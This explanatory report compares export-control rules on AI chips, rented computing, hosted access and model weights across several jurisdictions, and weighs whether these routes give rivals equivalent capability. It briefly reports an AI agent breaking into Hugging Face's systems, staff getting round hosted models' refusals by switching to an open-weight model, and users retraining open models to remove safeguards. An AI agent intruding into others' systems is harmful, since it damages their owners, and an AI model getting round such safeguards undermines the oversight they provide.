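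Sharing the file through a private link would be much harder to defend on free-speech grounds. If BIS forbade the developer to send the file to this one laboratory, no American reader would lose anything, and the developer could still publish its research. Mark and Scher mention a 2008 case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the court let the prosecution go ahead.

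## How do China, Europe and other jurisdictions draw the lines?

Other countries' laws matter because the Chinese laboratory could look for suppliers outside the United States, and because foreign customers increasingly want the models that Chinese laboratories make. Most of these laws start from the same idea as American law, that sending a controlled item abroad is an export and performing a service at home is not. They differ on what counts as sending, which China has now set out for AI models in more detail than any other jurisdiction.

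### China's technology catalogue

China controls exports through two main systems. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers military goods and items with both civilian and military uses. The commerce and science ministries also keep a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export ("prohibited") or need an export licence ("restricted"). The Ministry of Commerce's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), which announced the catalogue's latest revision, notes that technology with military uses falls under the Export Control Law system instead.

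The catalogue dates from 2001 and protects Chinese industries as well as national security. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes the 2025 revision, which restricted know-how in two fields where Chinese companies are strong. AI first became prominent in the catalogue in 2020, when the ministries restricted technology for recommending content to individual users. Many observers thought Beijing did this to gain a say in any forced sale of TikTok. BIS treated this technology in nearly the opposite way, exempting commercial recommender systems from its November 2026 rule.

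On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. The notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) groups the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comments closed on 15 November. The previous revision took about six and a half months from draft to final text. At a similar pace, the new list would take effect around the end of April 2027.

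### Which models does the draft cover?

The draft uses several tests for models. It could restrict those with two trillion or more parameters (another word for weights), or those with certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

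Anyone who has the file can check its number of parameters, which is an advantage over BIS's abandoned threshold of 10^26 training operations. But size is a poor guide to capability. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, and better training can make a small model outperform a large one. The capability test is presumably meant to catch such models. Because it is based on leading the world, it automatically becomes harder to meet as models improve, a benefit that 4E091 lacked. However, companies may find it harder to predict, because a model's coverage would depend partly on what competitors release.

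The other tests concern training data and use. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (What the "China AI ban" is about), an explainer from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says that the draft would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Both categories come from China's Data Security Law, which treats core data as more sensitive. These limits would apply regardless of the model's size. American export law has never classified a model by the secrecy of its training data, although someone who trained a model on controlled technical data might have to worry about what its answers revealed.

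The draft would restrict agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, if they performed well enough. It would prohibit them if they were also designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It prohibits technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, but only restricts technology for using it to find software flaws. This distinction is sensible because defenders need to find flaws too. But a single model may be able to find flaws and write malicious code, as the dispute over Anthropic's Fable showed, and a company would then have to decide which entry applied.

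For hardware, the draft covers know-how rather than products. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports restrictions on technology for designing AI chips that stack or closely package several pieces of silicon. Yuyuan Tantian also lists technology for fast connections between chips in large clusters. The ministry says products made with the listed technologies are not covered. Under the catalogue, a Chinese company could therefore sell its finished chips abroad without a licence, but would need one to license a covered design.

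### When does a model leave China?

China's commerce ministry answered this directly in a question-and-answer text carried by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The ministry then applied the test to the ways a company might supply a restricted model:

| Form of supply | Treatment under the draft |
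|---|---|
| Website, app, programming interface or software as a service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Model on a customer's servers abroad | Covered, and needs a licence |
| First open release | Covered, but gets an automatic licence |
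| Model already released openly | Outside the controls |

The first row distinguishes between giving access to a service and transferring the technology behind it, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes it. BIS's old opinions on cloud services draw the same distinction.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the ministry's test. If a model runs on a phone in São Paulo, its weights have left China. The ministry may think of a small model inside an app as a product, or it may not be worried about models that fit on a phone. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that the test depends on more than whether the weights leave China.

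The ministry also didn't say whether a company could offer foreigners hosted access to a *prohibited* model, such as one trained on core data. Its assurance about websites and programming interfaces refers only to *restricted* models. Under the main test, hosted access to a prohibited model should be allowed, since nothing is transferred. But a company would be unwise to rely on that without asking first, because a model trained on state secrets might reveal some of them in its answers.

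Beijing could also change its exemption for hosted models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

The rule would be awkward for foreign customers. A European hospital or bank that wants a Chinese model will often prefer to run it on its own servers, so that no patient or client data goes to China. If the model is restricted and not openly available, this arrangement would need a licence, while sending the data to China would not.

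### Open release by automatic licence

A Chinese developer that posts a restricted model's weights would need a licence, but the ministry describes the process as export on filing. Once the weights are public, the catalogue no longer applies to them. Kimi K3 is therefore outside the controls despite its 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot would need only a filing to release a successor in the same way.

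This creates a paradox similar to the one in 4E091. A developer could release a restricted model worldwide by filing a form, but would need a proper licence to install it for one firm in Brazil. The paradox is less stark in China because the ministry learns of an open release in advance, and officials could withhold the automatic licence if they changed their minds. An American developer that posts weights has no comparable duty and would have First Amendment grounds to resist one.

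Until the ministries adopt the final list, exporters have to register. The requirement took effect on the day of the notice and covers exports then under way. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party gain ownership or control of it. The ministry can also notify a company that it must register in other situations. This notice resembles BIS's is-informed letter, but registering is much less burdensome than having to get a licence.

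The rule on foreign control is broader than anything in the EAR. If an American company bought a Chinese start-up, the start-up might have to register even if its files and engineers stayed in Beijing. The United States reviews foreign takeovers too, but under a separate law.

Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests the process can be quick, but two prominent companies are a small sample, and the account had an obvious interest in showing that the rules were harmless. It also contrasted China's approach with American rules that sort countries into groups. The contrast is partly fair, since the draft applies to every destination. But the ministry has promised easier treatment for some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give countries friendly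 with Beijing some advantage.

Suppose a laboratory in Brazil asked Chinese suppliers for the same four things that the Chinese laboratory wants from American ones. Under the catalogue, it could buy Chinese chips without a licence. The ministry didn't discuss renting out chips located in China, but its test seems not to cover rentals, because the technology stays in the country. The laboratory could freely send prompts and download any weights already public. Only a private copy of a restricted model would require a full licence application.

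### How the European Union defines an export

If the Chinese laboratory turned to a European supplier, the main law would be Regulation 2021/821, which governs dual-use exports from all 27 member states. National authorities issue the licences. Much like American law, the regulation covers goods, software and technology, and its definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the EU by email, telephone or any other electronic means.

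The definition also includes "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. On a natural reading, a German company that puts a controlled design on a server and gives a customer in Shanghai the password has exported it, even if the customer never opens the file. BIS, by contrast, has said that such potential access is not a release.

Under this wording, a supplier that lets a Chinese customer use controlled software on a server in Frankfurt probably hasn't made the software available, because the wording refers to the software itself and the customer never receives a copy. One can argue that it has, since the customer can use all of the software's functions. The regulation doesn't settle the point as clearly as BIS did in 2014.

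The regulation also has no rule on cloud storage like the one BIS adopted in 2016, which exempts properly encrypted files. A French company that keeps controlled drawings on a server in Virginia has to consider whether uploading them is an export, and whether it has made them available to the provider's staff. National authorities may answer these questions differently. EU law doesn't generally treat showing technology to a foreign colleague inside the EU as an export, so the company faces less legal risk than an American one when it shares the drawings with its own employees.

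The EU's end-use controls also cover unlisted items. An exporter needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It is unclear whether China counts as such a country, because the regulation defines an embargo in terms of formal decisions and the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989. The regulation also controls technical assistance connected with listed items if it is meant for these uses. Technical assistance includes any technical service, so it might cover renting listed servers to a Chinese military laboratory, though it would not cover an ordinary commercial rental.

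### Are AI chips on the European list?

Annex I of the regulation lists controlled items, and the EU updates it roughly once a year. For a long time it mostly copied lists that governments had agreed internationally. Those agreements have become much harder to reach since Russia, a member of the main group that negotiates them, invaded Ukraine. In November 2025 the EU added items that lacked full international agreement. The European Commission described some of them as advanced computing circuits and assemblies, such as programmable logic devices. Customers can reconfigure the circuits in these chips after purchase, unlike those in Nvidia's AI chips.

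An older entry may matter more for AI servers. It covers computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70, a score that was designed for scientific supercomputers. The score counts trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, then multiplies them by 0.9 for certain processors and 0.3 for the rest:

- Eight H200s can do about 272 trillion such calculations per second. Even at the lower weight, the score is 272 × 0.3, or about 82.
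- Eight B300s, which are newer and far better for AI, can do only about 10 trillion. At the higher weight, the score is 9.

So the older server appears to need a European licence, while the newer one falls far below the limit. Nvidia gave up 64-bit performance in the B300 because AI rarely needs it. BIS avoids this mistake by basing its TPP score on the highest result across all number formats. A European exporter of B300s would still have to check the newer entries and any national list, since member states can add their own items.

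In practice, the American rules would usually decide the matter. Nvidia's chips remain subject to the EAR in Europe, so a Dutch reseller would need a BIS licence to send them to China whether or not Annex I lists them. European and American law would give different results if the laboratory bought the chips through a subsidiary in Ireland. A sale from the Netherlands to Ireland stays inside the EU, so it generally isn't an export under European law, and the regulation has no rule based on the buyer's headquarters. American law treats the subsidiary as Chinese, so the same sale needs a licence.

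### Publishing in Europe

Annex I has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so the public-domain exclusion has mattered little for them, but it would become important if the EU added an entry. The annex defines the public domain as software or technology that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction. This definition is close to the American definition of "published" and leaves the same doubt about the first upload.

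A Dutch case shows that the doubt can matter. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had found how bird flu could evolve to spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received it. His institution then went to court, arguing that the work was basic research on its way into the public domain. A district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

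The case arose under an earlier regulation with very similar wording. If a European government applied the same reasoning to a controlled AI model, the developer would need permission to post the weights, and the exclusion would protect only people who shared them afterwards. BIS has consistently taken the more generous view. European developers couldn't invoke the First Amendment, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and scientific research, and a court would have to weigh those rights.

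### The AI Act and forms of release

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, a company's duties depend on whether it has placed a model on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, it can do this through a programming interface, a direct download or a physical copy. Supplying a model for free can also count if done in the course of business. A Chinese company that serves Europeans from Hangzhou can therefore have the same basic duties as an American one that posts weights for Europeans to download, even though export law would put them in separate categories.

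This works because the AI Act regulates what comes into the EU. Regulators don't need to decide whether an item has crossed a border or whether a prompt releases technology, since a bad model can do European users the same harm however they reach it. That focus also gives the EU almost no power over the running example, because a French company that supplied a model only to the laboratory in China wouldn't be placing it on the EU market.

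The Act relaxes some rules for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They are exempt from both requirements if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

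The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't excuse the developer from any of these duties, whereas under 4E091 publication removed the control. Protecting weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, but testing is arguably more important for an open model because the developer can't fix it after release.

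The EU doesn't require a licence before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's withdrawal or recall. A company hosting a model can obey such an order in minutes, but someone who has posted the weights can only take down the page, which doesn't remove copies that others have downloaded. Regulators therefore have less power over released weights than over hosted models, even though the AI Act gives both the same legal status.

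### The United Kingdom

British law on dual-use exports still resembles the EU's because Parliament kept an older EU regulation when the country left. The EU's newer regulation applies in Northern Ireland. The Export Control Order 2008 covers transfers of software and technology by email, fax, telephone or other electronic media. Reading a controlled document aloud over the telephone can count as a transfer if the listener learns substantially the same thing as a reader would.

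The UK government's guidance on cloud storage is more helpful than the EU regulation. It is based mainly on where the sender and intended recipients are, rather than where the servers are. A company in Bristol can keep controlled files on a server in Virginia for its own British staff if it secures them properly. If it gives an engineer in Shanghai access, it has made a transfer to China, even if the server is in London.

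Britain doesn't have a general equivalent of the deemed export, but it controls some transfers within the country if the sender knows the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. In 2022 it also added China to the countries covered by its military end-use control, under which the government can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence. Naming China directly avoids the doubt over the EU's embargo.

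None of this would normally stop a British data centre from renting chips to the Chinese laboratory, because the laboratory would use the machines without receiving any controlled software or technology. The operator would still have to comply with BIS's November rule, so US law is the most likely to block the rental.

### Japan, Malaysia and Singapore

Japan controls goods and technology under separate articles of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The technology article covers providing technology abroad or to non-residents inside Japan. A foreigner who works at an office in Japan generally counts as a resident, so a Canadian engineer in Tokyo is usually treated like her Japanese colleagues. Since 2022 the rules have also covered residents under strong foreign influence, such as those paid by a foreign government. This is arguably a better test of risk than citizenship, the basis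 of the American rule that barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from using its models.

Japan is also clearer than most countries about publication. Its regulations exempt both technology that is already public and technology that someone provides in order to make it public. Fouchier would have had a much easier time under these rules. If Japan ever listed model weights, a developer could use the same exemption to post them, unless the government amended it.

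Malaysia comes closest to the running example. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for high-performance AI chips of American origin leaving the country, whether by export, transhipment or transit. Anyone planning such a shipment must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule was meant to stop traders from routing chips through Malaysia to China.

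A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them there, so it doesn't need a Malaysian permit to export them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. They planned to train models on rented servers and take the results home. Taking the trained weights out of Malaysia would require a permit only if Malaysia treated them as a strategic item or knew of a prohibited use.

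Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers both physical and electronic transfers, including making controlled technology available to people abroad. Singapore's list of dual-use goods largely follows the EU's. The government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but won't tolerate companies using deception to evade them. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive servers, which officials said might contain Nvidia chips. Because the charge was fraud and not an export offence, the case depended on what the men had told the suppliers, not on how Singapore classified the chips.

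### The four routes side by side

The table shows how each system would treat an ordinary commercial laboratory. The customer is the Chinese laboratory in every row except China's, where it is the Brazilian one. American law may still apply in the other countries.

| Supplier's country | Buy 1,000 chips | Rent 1,000 chips | Send prompts | Obtain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence for advanced chips | Login isn't an export; large rentals abroad restrict the chips | Ordinarily no licence | Public: none. Private: ordinarily none |
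| China (draft) | Chips outside the catalogue; some designs restricted | Apparently outside | Outside for restricted models | First open release: automatic licence. Private copy of restricted model: licence |
| European Union | Licence if listed | No general control | No general control | No entry for general-purpose models |
| United Kingdom | Licence if listed, or if officials give notice of military use | No general control | No general control | As in the EU |
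| Japan | Licence if listed | No general control | No general control | Public release expressly exempt |
| Malaysia | Permit for US-origin AI chips | No control on chips that stay | No general control | Permit only if a strategic item |
| Singapore | Permit if listed | No general control | No general control | Permit only if listed |

The systems agree most about prompts. None ordinarily treats an answer from a hosted model as an export of the model, though Washington did for 18 days in June 2026. They also agree that ordinary licensing doesn't reach weights that anyone can already download. This makes hosted and open models easy to sell across borders, but it doesn't protect customers if a government changes its policy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models, so most other governments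 have little to withhold in return.

The rules conflict most sharply over rented computing power and who owns the data centre. The United States restricts advanced chips according to where a company is headquartered, so its limits apply to Chinese-owned data centres anywhere in the world. China's draft would grant automatic licences for the technology that Chinese companies need to build and run their own computing centres abroad. Malaysia regulates the chips mainly when they leave the country. A Chinese company planning a data centre in Johor could therefore get quick approval from Beijing and need no Malaysian permit to operate it, but still need BIS's permission to install Nvidia's advanced chips.

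## Do the four routes give a rival the same capability?

The argument for treating the four routes alike is that a foreign laboratory can gain much the same capability through any of them. Advanced computing power is scarce, and each route gives the laboratory either some of that power or something others have made with it. If a government closes one route, the laboratory can therefore turn to another.

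Whether this is true depends on whether the routes are substitutes or complements. Two routes are substitutes if the laboratory can use either for the same job, as with chips in Shenzhen and chips in Malaysia. They are complements if it needs both, as with model weights and the chips to run them. Closing one of two substitutes delays the job or makes it more expensive, but closing one of two complements can stop it.

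*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the difference as waiting times. A laboratory with several independent routes to a capability waits only for the quickest, while one that needs several things at once waits for the slowest. If four substitute routes each have a constant success rate of 0.25 a year, any one of them would take four years on average, but the quickest would take an average of 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25), or one year. Closing one route lengthens that average to 1 ÷ (3 × 0.25) years, or about 16 months.

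Now suppose that one route has a rate of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The average wait is again one year, but closing the best route lengthens it to more than three years. So the equivalence claim holds only if the other routes are about as good as the closed one, or if the laboratory can improve them by trying harder.

### Comparing the routes

The four routes differ on at least five points that matter to a rival:

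| | Buy chips | Rent chips | Send prompts | Download weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it train models? | Yes | Yes, while the contract lasts | Only by using saved answers as training data elsewhere | Only with chips, but it needn't start from nothing |
| Can it run models at scale? | Yes, up to the chips' capacity | Yes, up to the capacity rented | Yes, within the host's limits | Only with chips |
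| Can the supplier withdraw access? | Hardly | Yes, except for results already copied out | Yes, except for saved answers | No |
| Can the supplier see the use? | No | Usually who and how much, often not what | Yes, prompts and answers | No |
| How many can benefit? | The owner and its customers | The renter and its customers | Anyone the host accepts | Anyone with enough chips |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that these differences allow more precise controls on rented chips than on exported ones, because a government can restrict the heaviest users without restricting the others.

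A host sees more than a cloud provider does and can refuse particular requests. Commey gives the example of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, whose systems an AI agent broke into in July 2026. Its staff sent records of the attack to hosted models for analysis, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Such safeguards can also stop attackers, but nobody has this control over a downloaded model.

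### What can 760 chips train?

A foreign data centre can supply about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to a Chinese company before BIS's November rule applies. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, which gives:

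760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a forty-third of 10^26, the threshold that BIS once used for model weights. The same chips would take ten and a half years to reach 10^26. A laboratory would need about 32,500 H100s to do it in 90 days.

The smaller number is still enough for a useful model. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, 2.3 × 10^24 operations would train a network with 30 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens. The laboratory would need more computing power for experiments and failed runs.

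A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't necessarily far behind, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. Better methods can also make up for weaker hardware. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reported that the Chinese company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, then a leading open-weight model, on H20 chips that American rules allowed it to buy. A laboratory that can't get the best chips at home can therefore use weaker ones instead of renting the best abroad, although it may need more chips and more engineering to get the same result.

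### How many chips does a downloaded model need?

Somebody else has already paid to train a downloaded model. An open-weight model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold the model and has 128 gigabytes left for running it. H100s have 80 gigabytes each, so the laboratory would need 13 for the weights alone and would probably use two eight-chip servers.

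Larger models need more chips. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. About 20 H200s would have enough memory to hold the model at one byte per weight, so Moonshot presumably recommends more to make the model run fast and to leave memory for many users' conversations. A small hospital can download Kimi K3 but probably can't run it.

Serving millions of people is a different matter. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had served its V3 and R1 models for a day with an average of about 1,800 H800s, which produced 168 billion tokens of answers. That is about 93 million tokens per chip. These models have 671 billion weights but use only 37 billion of them for any one token. A trillion-weight model built the same way could run at a similar speed, so DeepSeek's figure gives a rough idea of what 10 million daily users would require:

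| What each user does in a day | Tokens per user | Chips needed on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gets ten answers of 500 tokens | 5,000 | 540 |
| Gets ten answers with long reasoning, 5,000 tokens each | 50,000 | 5,400 |
| Has an agent do a million tokens of work | 1,000,000 | 108,000 |

The chip counts would be higher at busy times and lower with newer chips, but the range matters more than any one figure. Serving short answers to 10 million people takes fewer chips than the 760 in the training example, while giving all of those people busy agents takes more than three times as many chips as a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations.

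How useful downloaded weights are to a rival therefore depends on what the rival wants to do. An intelligence agency that wants to search for software flaws might need only a few servers. A government that hopes to raise productivity across its economy needs an enormous number of chips, even if the weights are free.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The best evidence that closing one route sends demand to another comes from Southeast Asia. Asia Times relays a *Financial Times* report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region to gain access to Nvidia's best chips. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

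Some of these projects were very large. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a possible cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. For training, they would have been nearly as useful as the same chips in China.

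Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. IAPS cited reports that remote access alone might add 60% to what China otherwise has, which would make remote access about 38% of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6). The two estimates are reasonably consistent, but both concern business that companies have reasons to keep secret.

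Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, became the best-known case. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Reuters later reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is much higher than the value of the chips Megaspeed is known to have bought.

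InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) (Nvidia chips worth $13.3 billion for customers from China) gives more detail on the Reuters report. One record covers a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips and involves Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The record amended an agreement under which the customer would rent computing power instead of buying hardware. The records don't establish who used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex in late November, and Alibaba said Apex had never broken American export rules.

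American prosecutors have since alleged that some hardware went to China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that an indictment from 8 December accuses a Chinese businessman of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging to ship the servers to China. Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, and no court has tested the allegation. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that people smuggle the company's chips abroad, according to eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026), but he told Congress he had seen no evidence of diversion through Megaspeed.

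Megaspeed grew quickly after the United States had largely stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, as we would expect if the equivalence claim were true. But demand for AI computing power was rising almost everywhere, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. The allegations also suggest a connection between the routes that the claim leaves out. A company that owns chips abroad and rents them to Chinese companies can, if it is dishonest, also supply chips to buyers in China.

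### Learning from a hosted model's answers

Distillation is the main reason to think that prompts could replace some of the computing power a laboratory uses for training. In January 2025, DeepSeek tested it by training an existing 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved only 47%.

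In that test, a strong model's answers helped the smaller model more than a good deal of additional training did. But the smaller model already knew a lot, and DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning. An American host may show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a rival less to learn from. The smaller model also did well on competition mathematics, but that doesn't mean it had acquired everything R1 could do.

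American companies say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million prompts through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed around 150,000 of the prompts to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the totals don't show how much the three companies' models improved.

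Learning from that many answers takes little computing power. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. One training pass over them, for a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, would take 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9), or about 3 × 10^21 operations. The 760 H100s could do that in under three hours. A hundred passes would take about 12 days.

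But the laboratory must first train or download a capable model, so distillation saves only part of the work and still depends on the other routes. The host may also notice the distillation, because getting enough useful answers usually takes many prompts. Anthropic's account suggests that a host can identify such a campaign, though perhaps only after millions of exchanges.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

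A laboratory that loses its account for a hosted model can download an open-weight model instead, but the leading open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones in tests of cyber abilities. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in July 2026 that they performed about as well on such tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's tests from January to September 2025.

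Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. In August 2025, the gap was already small on a test of practical knowledge in biology, where OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of its leading closed models.

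Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude an attacker's other costs, such as skilled staff.

These estimates of the gap rest on limited evidence. AISI based part of its July finding on only a handful of simulated networks and didn't publish a model-by-model breakdown for 2025. Comparing release dates also leaves out models that companies use internally but haven't released. A gap of several months can matter a great deal if a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, because defenders may have fixed those flaws by the time an open-weight model can find them.

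The Chinese laboratory can already get strong open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI without any American company's help. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. An American release would add much to the laboratory's capability only if the model were clearly better than the Chinese ones.

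### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Commey's paper questions the case for withholding open-weight models by pointing to other routes. In its hypothetical example, a laboratory withholds the weights of a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, and defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, then look for substitutes. The adversaries might steal a model, distil one or train their own, while many defenders can do none of these things.

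In the model, each group has a constant rate, λ, of finding a good enough substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Because an open release would give the AI model to everybody at once, this probability is also the extra access that the release provides.

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits for a substitute are about 13 and 17 months. The chance of still having no substitute after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Releasing a model that is equally useful to both groups therefore helps defenders more. If λ is instead 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, those chances are 82% and 22%, and releasing the model helps adversaries much more.

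To decide whether release is good overall, Commey adds the benefits of wider use and subtracts the harm from attacks, including those by opportunists who would use a model only if it were easy to get. Open release also carries a one-time cost because nobody can recall the weights. The paper then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
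|---|---:|
| Release the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then release | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or restrict access | 18.3% |
| Release the weights with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

These percentages show how often each policy is best within ranges that Commey chose for illustration and didn't estimate from data, and Commey stresses that they are not probabilities. Restricted access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. In the main example, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards.

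Two other assumptions also matter for the equivalence claim. Commey treats a substitute as either good enough or useless, while a real one may be seven months behind and good enough for only some jobs. Commey also assumes that nothing slows all of an adversary's routes at once. A chip shortage could do that, since the adversary needs chips to train its own model, to learn from another model's answers and to run stolen weights.

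The model also discounts future harm at 35% a year, so harm ten years away counts for only about 3% as much as harm today. The one-time harm that the model assigns to release therefore has to account for most of the danger from weights that stay available for decades, and Commey had to assume the size of that harm. The paper is most useful for identifying what officials would have to measure. It gives them a reason to ask which adversaries a restriction would delay, but not enough to decide whether to allow a particular release.

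### What can the supplier take back?

The strongest objection to treating the four routes as equivalent is that a supplier can cut off rented access but can't recall released weights. Egan and Heim used a version of this argument against a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers. As long as the customers rent, the provider can respond to new evidence, and the government can tighten the rules without finding chips that have already shipped.

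Suppliers do use this power. Anthropic switched off two hosted models within hours in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital removed Megaspeed as a tenant. A developer cannot do this after releasing a model's weights. Zhang lists the abilities it gives up, including updating safety filters, monitoring use, closing accounts and shutting the system down. Users can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

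This is a convincing reason to treat renting chips and releasing weights as different risks, but cutting off a customer works only if the supplier acts in time. ByteDance's planned cluster could have completed a very large training run in 36 days. If a customer copies the weights home before the provider closes the account, it keeps the model just as securely as someone who downloaded released weights. For large training runs, renting chips is therefore closer to buying them than the supplier's power to end the contract suggests.

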